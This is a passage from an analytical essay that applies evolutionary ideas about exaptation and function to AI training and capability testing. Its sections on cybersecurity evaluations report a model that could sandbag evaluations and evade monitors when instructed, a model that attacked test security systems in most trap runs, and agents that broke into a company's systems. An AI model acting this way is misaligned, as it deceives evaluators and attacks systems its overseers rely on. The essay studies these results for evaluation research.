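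The principle is good, but this example supports it poorly. Birds still need to keep warm, so someone who knew nothing about dinosaurs could explain the heat-retaining features from present use. A better example is a feature that no present use explains, such as the number of bones in a giraffe's neck. Pievani and Sanguettoli (2020) take this case from Tecumseh Fitch in *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett's Criticism*. Almost every mammal has seven neck vertebrae, even the narwhal, which seems to have no neck. Extra vertebrae would have been a simpler way to build a long neck, and the advantages of a long neck don't explain why the giraffe has seven very long ones. The number probably became fixed in early mammals. Mayer gives human choking as a similar example. Air and food cross paths in the throat because mammals inherited that layout from reptilian ancestors,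 and he remarks that no engineer would have designed it.

Buss and colleagues have a good reply to anyone who thinks that present use explains everything about a trait, but neither Mayer nor Dennett thinks that. Mayer and Dennett doubt that the word exaptation adds anything to a trait's history, and Buss and colleagues' own evidence supports that doubt. They list 30 recent findings about humans that came from thinking about adaptation, and report that they could not find one that came from thinking about exaptation.

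Pievani and Sanguettoli cite later research in which the idea of exaptation was of some use. One study concerned a gene that is active in the bones and muscles of mice. In human nerve cells, it affects the shape of the branches that receive signals, and the researchers proposed that primates had co-opted it. Even in this case, the explanation comes from the gene's history, and the label only summarises that history. The distinction between adaptation and exaptation is real as long as we name the feature and the use, but we learn much less from knowing which label applies than from knowing what happened.

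### Capability thresholds

When AI companies decide whether a model is safe to release, they mostly take Bock's approach. Several have published safety frameworks, documents that state in advance which dangerous capabilities would call for stronger protections. A capability threshold is the level of skill that triggers those protections, and dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model has reached it. These tests are closer to the work of anatomists, who, as Sterelny and Griffiths explain, can study how a knee bends without asking how it evolved. The tests don't measure anything like fitness.

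OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish. Neither condition refers to the model's training or to the purpose for which it learned the skill.

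In an earlier notice, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach this level. It had placed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were public, so the model might have seen them during training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra*. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

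Experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system with unusually strong defences. OpenAI reports that the model built a chain of exploits that worked as soon as the browser opened a web page file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier that separates the browser from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber skills.

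There is a strong case for ignoring history in a decision like this. A criminal can do the same damage with a model that writes exploits whether it learned by practising attacks or by repairing code. Ignoring history also means the developer doesn't have to settle what the skill is for, which even complete training records may leave open. Testing can reveal skills that nobody meant to teach, as long as someone thinks to test for them. If a harmless origin counted in a model's favour, developers would have a reason to describe its training as harmless.

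Outside testers can also run such tests, without seeing any training records. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

This last result doesn't refute OpenAI's, because one working exploit proves that a model can build one, while a failed attempt may be due to the target, the tools or the time allowed. A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the release, describes tests in which researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors and found that it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model had instructions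 to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its skills of its own accord. It does make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill.

### Predicting what nobody tested

Testers need to know some of a model's training history even to interpret a high score. Astra could have scored 100% by building exploits or by remembering them. Testing on newer flaws helps only because the testers know something about what the model could have seen in training. Even then, the drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much Astra had remembered, because the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

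The same difficulty arises when testers measure what a model tends to do. AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had earlier broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI turned the test's hardest tasks into a trap, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never tried.

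Astra may have learned to respect limits in general, learned to avoid this kind of trap, or recognised that it was in a test. Any of these would produce the same score of zero, but they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI accepts that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Six days after publishing the system card, it revised the section on these tests to explain which of them it had built after training and how the trap related to that training. Readers need this history to judge how far the zero will generalise.

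Bock argued that biologists should observe an animal in its normal environment. An unreleased model has no such environment yet, because its users will bring tasks that no tester has thought of. In principle, the model's weights determine how likely it is to give any response to any input. Someone who fully understood the weights would not need to know the model's training history, but testers see only a sample of its behavior.

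Results from a sample of tests can be misleading. GPT-4 scored well on ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 but failed on a shift of 2. McCoy and colleagues could expect this failure because they knew what kind of text the model had learned from. A tester without that knowledge could have found the failure by trying all 25 shifts. But nobody can test a model on every piece of software, or with every way of asking it to attack that software. Knowing how the model was trained helps a tester choose what to try next.

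## The view that later selection gives a trait a new function

Most traits go through many periods of selection, just as most models go through several stages of training. If selection has favoured a trait for its new use for millions of years, it seems arbitrary to count only the selection that came before. Some biologists and philosophers therefore take a middle position. They agree with Williams that a trait's function depends on past selection, but they include selection after co-option. On this view, a newly co-opted trait has only an effect in its new use. It gains a function once selection starts to reshape or preserve it for that use.

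Sterelny and Griffiths ask why the first selection pressure should have a special status. Biologists want to explain why an animal has a trait today, and the explanation depends on why the trait lasted as well as why it arose. Sterelny and Griffiths take an example from Darwin, who suggested that angry primates first bared their teeth to prepare for an attack or to show that they could fight. The expression later became a signal of anger. Humans rarely fight with their teeth, so its use as a signal explains why we still have the expression. Sterelny and Griffiths would call a trait an adaptation for every purpose that helps to explain its survival.

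### Reshaping and upkeep

Gould and Vrba give milk as an example of selection after co-option. Egg white and nasal mucus contain lysozyme, an enzyme that kills bacteria by dissolving their cell walls. Mammals also make alpha-lactalbumin, a milk protein so similar to lysozyme that the two must be related. Alpha-lactalbumin doesn't dissolve cell walls but causes another enzyme, which does a different job elsewhere in the body, to produce the sugar in milk. It probably arose when a spare copy of the lysozyme gene changed until its protein could do this. Gould and Vrba treat the new protein as an adaptation for making milk sugar, and lysozyme as an exaptation in relation to it.

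So they say each improvement has a function in the new use, while the structure that was already there has only an effect. Supporters of the middle position think the old structure can gain a function too, even if selection never alters it.

Jerome Wakefield, one of Buss's co-authors, argued for this view. Buss and colleagues quote him as saying that exaptations almost always involve structural changes, which selection has to explain. He also thought that even an unchanged trait needs selection to last. New mutations keep appearing, and every organ uses energy that the body could use elsewhere, so a trait that stops being useful gradually decays. If a co-opted trait still works after a very long time, selection must have kept removing the worse versions.

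This shows that the trait must still be useful in some way, but the new use may not be what preserves it. The black heron would need its wings for flying even if it stopped shading the water with them. Selection for flight alone could maintain the wings, in which case shading would not help explain why they persist. Bared teeth fit Wakefield's argument better, because people have mostly given up the old use.

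A released model is different because its weights don't decay, so a skill that nobody uses will be as good in ten years as it is today. Wakefield's argument applies only while the developer is still training the model, when learning one skill can damage another. Even then, I expect the heron's situation to be common. If a developer keeps rewarding a model for repairing code, the model will stay good at finding faults, which keeps it useful to intruders even though no reward ever depended on an intrusion.

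### Whether exaptations have functions

Buss and colleagues make this view part of their definition of exaptation, using the word only for traits with a new biological function and calling any other new use an effect or a by-product. Gripping a tennis racket is a new use of the hand, but tennis doesn't explain why people have hands, so they don't count the hand as an exaptation for tennis. For the same reason, they don't count the brain as an exaptation for reading. Gould had described culturally useful features of the brain as exaptations, and they accuse him of using his own word inconsistently.

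The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and Gould himself rejected this definition in a paper published in 2017, fifteen years after Gould's death. They complained that some of his opponents had hijacked the word and taken a misstatement of his as confirmation that an exaptation has a function designed by evolution, which would make it a version of an adaptation. Lloyd and Gould insisted that it is not. They also objected to standards of evidence for exaptation that were based on an adaptationist worldview.

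They are right about the original meaning. Gould and Vrba wrote in 1982 that "Adaptations have functions; exaptations have effects." But Gould's 1991 definition describes a trait co-opted for its current "function", so he caused some of the confusion. Gould and Vrba had also required an exaptation to improve fitness, and playing tennis presumably doesn't, so Buss and colleagues had some grounds for excluding it.

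This leaves open whether later selection can give a trait a new function. Someone who thinks it can may keep Gould and Vrba's meaning of "exaptation" and say that the trait was an exaptation when it first served the new use and has since gained a function in that use.

### How recent the selection must be

If every period of selection counts, a trait never loses a function, even one that stopped being useful long ago. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith avoided this in 1994 with his "modern history" theory, which defines a trait's function as whatever recent selection favoured it for, provided that this helps to explain why the trait exists now.

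Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, sets out the reasons for the theory that a trait's function depends on recent selection before criticising it. Some eels stun their prey with electric organs that they may originally have used only to sense it. The organs are plainly for stunning now, and biologists can find out more about recent selection than about the eels' remote ancestors. The theory also accounts for vestiges. When a species moves into dark caves and goes blind, its eyes no longer have a function, even though selection once favoured them for seeing. Paul Griffiths, who held a similar theory, proposed that the "recent" period should be long enough for a useless trait to have decayed noticeably, given the population size and mutation rate.

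Schwartz objects that selection may not have acted recently even on a vital trait. Selection can favour one version of a trait only if individuals differ, and it may remove those differences by favouring animals that develop the trait reliably. Fruit flies provide some evidence for this. When researchers introduced random genetic changes, the traits that mattered most to fitness varied least.

Selection may also preserve a trait for an unexpected reason. Researchers expected the mouse gene Syk to matter for B cells, a type of immune cell. When they bred mice without the gene, most died before birth or soon after, apparently because Syk also helps form blood vessels. Selection may therefore preserve Syk because of its role in forming blood vessels, regardless of how much it helps the immune system.

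Godfrey-Smith accepted that if traits persist mostly through inertia, many claims about function will be false. Schwartz thinks this is unacceptable, because biologists seldom know whether the necessary selection has occurred. He would require only that selection favoured the trait for the use at some time, perhaps long ago, and that the use has recently helped the trait's owners to survive and reproduce.

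Both proposals are awkward to apply to a language model. A released model doesn't survive and reproduce as an animal does, so Schwartz's condition about recent benefit has no clear equivalent. To use Godfrey-Smith's theory, we would have to decide which stage of training is recent. Suppose a developer rewards a model for working attacks and later trains it to refuse requests for them. If only the last stage counts, attacking is no longer a function of the skill, and the skill is a sort of vestige. But while a cave animal's useless eyes decay over the generations, the model may still be able to attack as well as ever, so anyone who wants to know what it could do should look at every stage of training.

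### Play-Doh and WD-40

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) apply the idea of a changed function to large language models (LLMs). They start with two household products. Play-Doh was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner, but children began to play with it, and the manufacturer started selling it as a toy and added colours and moulds to make it a better one. WD-40's makers designed it to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it to loosen rust or as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues find no good evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it better at either. They conclude that Play-Doh became a toy, while WD-40 is still only a water displacer, even if it lubricates well.

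They think language models resemble Play-Doh, because after pretraining, developers make them better at answering questions, giving advice and telling jokes. This makes a model more than a next-token predictor, although it still produces its answers one token at a time.

Wakefield and Godfrey-Smith might disagree with Grzankowski and colleagues about WD-40. If most customers buy it as a lubricant, then lubrication helps to explain why shops still stock it, just as signalling helps to explain why people still bare their teeth. Grzankowski and colleagues seem to require that a thing be redeveloped for a new use before that use counts as its function, whereas Wakefield and Godfrey-Smith would accept that it is kept for that use, even if the formula stays the same. The difference could matter for AI, because a company may keep an old model on sale for a use it never trained the model for.

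We also have to make the comparison one use at a time. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions politely redevelops it for that use, but we can't infer from this whether writing fraudulent emails is more like the toy or the lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues make a related point with two imaginary models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why only the baseball model can answer questions about the pitchers of the 1970s. A critic could reply that the two models learned to predict different text. But on either account, we have to look at what the training favoured, because the general name of the method doesn't specify it.

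### A calculation

Grzankowski and colleagues also describe a formal connection between reinforcement learning and evolution. In a simple learning model, each possible response has a weight that determines how often the learner chooses it, and the weight increases when the response succeeds. If we treat the weights as the proportions of types in a population, and the rewards as their fitness, we have a simple model of natural selection. We can then put the middle position into numbers.

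Take the model that learns to repair code, and suppose that in a few of its attempts it writes a working attack on the faulty program before it writes the patch. Let p be the share of attempts that include an attack. Let r₁ be the mean reward for attempts with an attack, and r₀ the mean reward for attempts without one. Each attempt either succeeds and scores 1 or fails and scores 0, and after each round the developer trains the model to imitate its successes. If it learns to do so exactly, the new share is

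p′ = p·r₁ / (p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the share with an attack divided by the share without:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × (r₁ / r₀)

Each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rewards. Suppose p = 0.02, r₁ = 0.9 and r₀ = 0.6. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 include an attack, and 18 of those succeed. Another 588 succeed out of the 980 without an attack. The model then learns from 606 successes, of which 18, or about 3%, include an attack. If r₁ and r₀ don't change, the share reaches 54% after ten rounds.

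If attempts with and without an attack earned the same reward, the share would stay at 2%. If attempts with an attack averaged a reward of only 0.5, the share would fall to about 0.3% after ten rounds. If the model never wrote an attack, p would be zero and no reward could raise it.

Some training methods follow this rule, at least in theory. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) analyses a method in which a model learns from its own actions, giving more weight to those that earned more reward. It proves that each update multiplies an action's probability by its expected reward divided by the average reward. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this update as equivalent to training on successes. Companies often use more elaborate algorithms, which can change the probabilities by different amounts.

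On the middle position, attacking gains a function if training makes it more common, or keeps it common, because attacks earn more reward. The share p measures how often the model attacks, not how skilfully, but the same rule applies among attacks. If skilful attacks earn more reward than clumsy ones, they will make up a growing share of all attacks, and the model will get better at attacking, which would be the counterpart of secondary adaptation.

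### Why a rising rate can mislead

It is hard to show that the "because" in that criterion holds. Suppose the reward depends on careful testing, with careful attempts averaging 0.9 and hasty ones 0.5. Every attempt with an attack is careful, as are a quarter of those without one. The averages are then the same as before, 0.9 with an attack and 0.6 without, and the first round again raises the share of attacks from 2% to 3%. But the attacks themselves add nothing to the reward, so in Sober's terms there is selection of attacks but not selection for them.

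In this example, the difference becomes visible in the later rounds. As hasty attempts become rarer, the attempts without attacks catch up in reward, and the share of attacks levels off at about 7.5% instead of passing 50%. The later rounds wouldn't show the difference if the model tested carefully only when it also wrote an attack, because the two habits would then rise together throughout.

An experiment would be more reliable. If the grader gives credit for a working attack, the developer can remove that credit, leave every other reward as it was, and retrain the model from the same starting point. Attacks will stop becoming more common if the credit was driving the increase, but will rise as before if they were rising along with careful testing. The developer has to remove only the credit that the attacks themselves earn, because taking points off every attempt with an attack until those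 attempts scored the same on average as the rest would stop the rise in either case, and we couldn't learn its cause.

If the grader rewards only the finished patch, there is no separate credit for attacks that the developer could remove, but an attack may still help by showing the model where the fault is. The developer could instead block attacks in a random half of the model's attempts and see whether those patches are worse. This resembles breeding mice without Syk and carries a similar risk, because blocking attacks might also disable some ordinary testing that the model needs.

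Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that the odds rule doesn't predict. Random rewards favour nothing, so on average r₁ equals r₀ for every habit. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse.

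Researchers disagree about what caused the gains. Some attribute them to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the model's probabilities, which may amplify the model's existing habits, in this case reasoning in code. Others suspect that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Still others think the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and attribute them to the model's strength. Whichever explanation is right, a trait's increase during training isn't enough to show that reward favoured it.

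*Mirage or Method?* (2025) comes closer to the experiment we need because it compares the same habit under different rewards. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles and counted how often the model used code in its reasoning. Correct rewards made code less common, while random rewards and rewards for format did not significantly reduce it. A Llama model almost never used code before or after training. Using code is harmless here, but a developer could study a harmful habit in the same way.

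Reward may also have acted at an earlier stage than the one under investigation. Suppose ten rounds of training raise the share of attacks to 54%. The developer then starts a new stage in which attacks don't affect the reward, and the share stays at 54%. Someone who examined only the new stage would find no selection for attacks, and removing a reward there would change nothing. The developer would have to repeat the earlier stage without the reward, starting from a copy of the model saved before that stage.

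OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless habit whose origin was hard to trace. With GPT-5.1, the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. A reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest. A feedback loop in training still spread the habit to responses in other styles.

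OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. The model may still have had the habit, because OpenAI had only stopped offering the setting in which it was most common. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. It had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. An investigator who looked only at rewards for GPT-5.5's available personalities could have missed where the habit came from.

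OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered text with creature words out of its training data. Making both changes is a sensible way to stop the model from mentioning goblins, but if a later model does stop, we won't know whether the reward or the text had been keeping the habit going. To find out, OpenAI would have to train one copy with only the reward removed and another with only the text filtered.

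A habit can also become so common that training no longer shows whether the reward favours it. If every attempt includes an attack, there are no attempts without one to compare. This is Schwartz's problem of vital traits that no longer vary. A developer has an advantage over a biologist because the developer could restore the variation by blocking attacks in some attempts.

The calculation does not help if the harmful situation never comes up in training. The code-repairing model may never encounter a live server until a customer gives it access to one. No training attempt would then include a break-in, so the calculation would have no break-in reward to remove. Supporters of the middle position would have to agree with Williams that the break-in is an effect.

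The developer could still find out whether some other reward had made the break-in more likely. It could, for example, train several copies of the model, leaving out the reward for practice attacks in one and the reward for careful testing in another, and then give them all access to the same simulated server. If the copy trained without the reward for practice attacks breaks in less often, what the others learned from those attacks has carried over to the server. If all the copies break in equally often, the cause may lie in pretraining, or the skill of repairing code may already include most of what an intruder needs.

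## How much of a new use is already present in the old skill

If every copy of the code-repairing model breaks in equally often, the developer still has to find out how much of the new use was already present in the old skill. Biologists have studied the same problem in proteins and bacterial chemistry, where they can count the changes.

### From killing bacteria to making milk sugar

Alpha-lactalbumin, the protein that helps mammals make milk sugar, arose from a spare copy of the gene for lysozyme. Gould and Vrba cite Susumu Ohno's argument that only a spare copy could change so much, because selection would remove most of the necessary mutations from a gene the organism still needed.

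Irwin, Biegel and Stewart (2011), in *Evolution of the mammalian lysozyme gene family*, report that the two proteins share about 40% of their amino acids and have nearly the same three-dimensional shape.

Alpha-lactalbumin acts on an enzyme found in most tissues. The enzyme normally attaches one sugar, galactose, to other sugars as the cell builds its proteins. To make milk sugar, it must attach galactose to glucose, which it binds very weakly. According to *Prolactin-induced Subcellular Targeting of GLUT1 Glucose Transporter in Living Mammary Epithelial Cells*, alpha-lactalbumin briefly joins the enzyme and creates a binding site for glucose, which strengthens the binding about 500-fold. The enzyme can then work with the amount of glucose in a mammary cell.

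Chickens make no milk and have no alpha-lactalbumin, but *The Chicken Genome Contains Two Functional Nonallelic β1,4-Galactosyltransferase Genes* reports that both chicken versions of its partner enzyme respond to the protein. The simplest explanation is that the enzyme could already respond to alpha-lactalbumin before milk existed, so it had a latent ability to make milk sugar and needed only that protein to do it.

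How much of the new use was already present therefore depends on what we count. The partner enzyme needed little or no change to respond. The lysozyme copy kept its shape but lost its old activity and gained the ability to work with the enzyme. Lysozyme and the copy now differ in 60% of their amino acids, but this overstates the change the new use required, because both proteins have kept changing since they separated.

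Some of the change may also have come before milk. *Using Amino Acid Correlation and Community Detection Algorithms to Identify Functional Determinants* dates the gene duplication to about 300–400 million years ago, but Irwin and colleagues consider the origin of these genes unresolved. A few mammals and birds have a third protein that kills bacteria, as lysozyme does, and binds calcium, as alpha-lactalbumin does. If alpha-lactalbumin descends from a protein like this, its ability to bind calcium predates its role in milk.

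New uses differ in how much change they require. Wagner (2020), in *Information Theory and Exaptation*, contrasts the bat's wing, which required extensive changes to a forelimb, with crystallins, the proteins that bend light in the lens of the eye. Some crystallins are existing enzymes that the body began to make in the lens. Other new uses need no genetic change at all, as when a protein that protects bacteria from one antibiotic also breaks down others.

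### Foods that a network was never selected for

Examples like these can't show how common latent uses are. *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems* (Barve and Wagner, 2013) estimates how common they are for one kind of trait, the ability to live on a particular food. A bacterium's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that turns food into the materials of a new cell. Barve and Wagner asked whether a network that lets a bacterium live on one food usually lets it live on others too.

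They calculated what each network could do with a standard method called flux balance analysis. It looks for reaction rates v that satisfy

S·v = 0

where S records how many molecules of each substance each reaction makes or uses up. The equation requires the cell to use each internal substance as fast as it makes it. Within limits on each rate, a program then finds the rates that give the most growth. A network counted as viable on a food if it could make all 63 of the essential building blocks from it, with no other source of carbon.

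To sample networks, Barve and Wagner started with the 1,397 reactions of the bacterium *E. coli*. They added a reaction chosen at random from a list of 5,906, then deleted one at random. If the deletion left the network unable to support life on glucose, they tried a different deletion. After 5,000 such swaps, more than enough to erase any resemblance to *E. coli*, they saved the network and continued until they had 500. They tested each network on 49 other foods, then repeated the whole procedure with each of those foods in place of glucose.

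Of the networks that had to live on glucose, 96% could also live on at least one other food, and the average was 4.86 other foods. The average was 9.75 for networks selected on acetate but only 0.1 for those selected on deoxyadenosine, a component of DNA. The abstract's figure of "up to 44" other foods for glucose counts every food that at least one of the 500 networks could use, and no single network could use all 44.

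Spare reactions explain some of a metabolic network's latent uses but not all of them, because even a network with none to spare can often do something else. *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism* (Hosseini and Wagner, 2016) examined all 2⁵¹ combinations of 51 central reactions, about 2 million billion networks, on ten foods. Larger networks had more latent uses. Of the 161 networks that were minimal for glucose, meaning that they couldn't lose a single reaction and still live on it, 154 could live on another food as well. For α-ketoglutarate, only 80 of 970 minimal networks could.

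These calculations are about possible networks and assume that every food can get into the cell. *E. coli* is also known to live on all 50 foods, so the averages may not hold for more unusual ones. Quanta Magazine (2013) reported that outside researchers saw the study as an initial step towards measuring the role of exaptation, at least in this system. Experiments with real bacteria have also found latent uses. Barve and Wagner cite strains of *Pseudomonas putida* that researchers evolved to grow better on the sugar xylose. The strains could then use another sugar, arabinose, equally well, although their ancestors couldn't use it at all.

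Other new uses take several steps. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* argues that bacteria can build a complex pathway one reaction at a time if each reaction lets them use a new food. In its laboratory experiment, *E. coli* that had evolved to use one new food adapted much more easily to a second, even though the original bacteria had no latent ability to use the second. Similarly, an AI model with a given skill may not yet be able to put it to a harmful use, but may need little further training to learn how.

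### A signal for backtracking

Researchers can look directly inside a language model for the mechanisms behind an old skill. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. We can picture this list, the model's internal activity at that point, as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A steering vector is a direction in this space that researchers add to the activity while the model writes, to see how its behaviour changes.

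Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used steering vectors to study backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model that has had only pretraining, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same model after fine-tuning on reasoning written by a larger model. The fine-tuned model backtracks, but the base model doesn't.

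They had the reasoning model work through 300 problems, and another model, GPT-4o, marked the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran the same texts through each version and recorded its activity about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The steering vector was

v = (mean activity before a backtrack) − (mean activity overall)

One vector came from the base model's activity and another from the reasoning model's. Both worked best when taken from around layer 10 of 32.

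When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the reasoning model, the reasoning model backtracked much more, about as much as it did with its own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. So the base model already had a signal that could trigger backtracking, but only the fine-tuned model responded to it by backtracking. The chicken's enzyme is the reverse case, because it can respond to alpha-lactalbumin but is never exposed to it.

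The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. This measure compares directions and ignores length:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to 0, so 0.74 is high, although it still corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees. We should expect some similarity anyway, since one model is a modified copy of the other and both were processing the same text. The steering result is therefore stronger evidence of a shared signal than the similarity is.

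Perhaps any disturbance would make the reasoning model backtrack. To check, Ward and colleagues tried five other changes:

- adding the model's average activity
- adding random noise
- amplifying the activity already present
- adding a vector from sentences that made deductions
- adding a vector from sentences that set up the problem

The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of these. But random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, and the researchers' impression, which they left unexplained, was that the text stayed coherent and the model really did backtrack more. The reasoning model may start backtracking easily, in which case part of the vector's effect may have little to do with what the vector represents.

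They also checked whether the vector simply made words like "wait" more likely. The base model's vector did not point towards those words, so it seems to represent something more abstract. This could plausibly be uncertainty about the previous step, since predicting text requires anticipating when a writer is about to have doubts, but the experiment doesn't identify what the vector represents.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking mostly by counting "wait" and "hmm". They read the sentences this method picked out and judged about 83% to be real backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model. The signal was present in much of the text where no backtracking followed and was sometimes absent where backtracking did follow, so they think it is one of several triggers. They describe the result as an existence proof and say most of the mechanism remains unknown.

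This reasoning model learned by imitating another model's text, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have done. Finding one part that existed before fine-tuning also doesn't establish how much of the skill was latent, because fine-tuning may have built new machinery around that part.

### Old parts in a new order

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked at the whole course of a model's reasoning instead of a single signal. They studied four pairs of base and reasoning models, including the pair that Ward and colleagues used. For each sentence a model wrote, they recorded its activity and compressed it into a short list of numbers, z. They then assumed that the model moves between a few hidden states, each with its own rule for how the activity changes from one sentence to the next:

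zₜ₊₁ = Aₛ·zₜ + bₛ + noise

Here s is the current state, and A and b are the numbers that define its rule. A separate table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other.

In all four pairs, the reasoning model moved between states more predictably. On a scale where 0 means every next state is equally likely, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.60 for the Llama pair and from 0.39 to 0.61 for the smallest pair. The difference remained when Harrasse and colleagues looked only at problems both models had solved. They conclude that fine-tuning for reasoning reorganises the model's processing as a whole.

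The evidence for the "persistent" states in the title is less consistent across model pairs. The chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair, but barely changed in two of the other pairs. Each model also wrote its own answers here, whereas Ward and colleagues gave both models the same text. A model that writes more orderly text would presumably have more orderly activity, so this method can't easily separate a change in the model's internal workings from a change in what it writes.

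The two papers' findings are more compatible than they seem, because a model can keep its old signals and still learn to use them in a new order. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies and stabilises structure already in the base model. They also shifted a base model's activity towards the reasoning model's pattern of changes, without altering any weights, and it then did better on hard problems that it had consistently failed. This suggests that the base model could already carry out many of the steps but lacked a good way to organise them. However, the shifts were derived from the reasoning model, so they may have supplied some of what the base model was missing.

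### Adding skills or drawing them out

Researchers have argued about the same issue from test scores. Harrasse and colleagues describe a growing body of work which holds that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to follow lines of reasoning that the base model could already produce. The main evidence comes from letting models try each problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

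1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Models trained with reinforcement learning usually win when k is small. When k is large, the base model sometimes catches up or overtakes them.

Suppose, for example, that a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 6% to 45%. With 300 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first. Training made the model reliable at a problem it could already sometimes solve, but the model lost its ability to solve the other.

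This evidence has a weakness, because almost anything becomes possible with enough attempts. The answer to a mathematics problem is often a single number, which a model can sometimes reach by faulty reasoning. Long tasks raise a deeper difficulty, because small gains at each step can greatly change how often a model finishes. If a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete the task in 36% of attempts. Someone who examines single steps would conclude that training drew out skills the model already had, while someone who examines finished tasks would conclude that it added a new one. The finished task matters more to the victim of a cyberattack, which may take many steps in a row.

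Harrasse and colleagues also cite research arguing that base models already have many of the behaviours involved in reasoning, and that later training mostly teaches them when to use each one. If so, training changes propensities more than skills. The result from Ward and colleagues fits this well, since the signal was there but did not yet lead to backtracking.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone. Some copies imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, and another learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives percentage scores for the base model, the copy that imitated step-by-step reasoning, and the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

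| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a model's programming, which the training never rewarded, and shifted the model's internal activity less than imitation did. We would expect a large gain from a small shift if training mostly drew out existing skills. But this is only weak evidence, because Huan and colleagues measured the shift along two main directions, and a small change in another direction could matter a great deal.

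The jump in planning is hard to interpret because there are two possible explanations. Training on mathematics may have taught the model to plan, or the base model may already have been able to plan but seldom gave its answer in a form the test could score. Both kinds of training raised the score by a similar amount, which makes the second explanation plausible.

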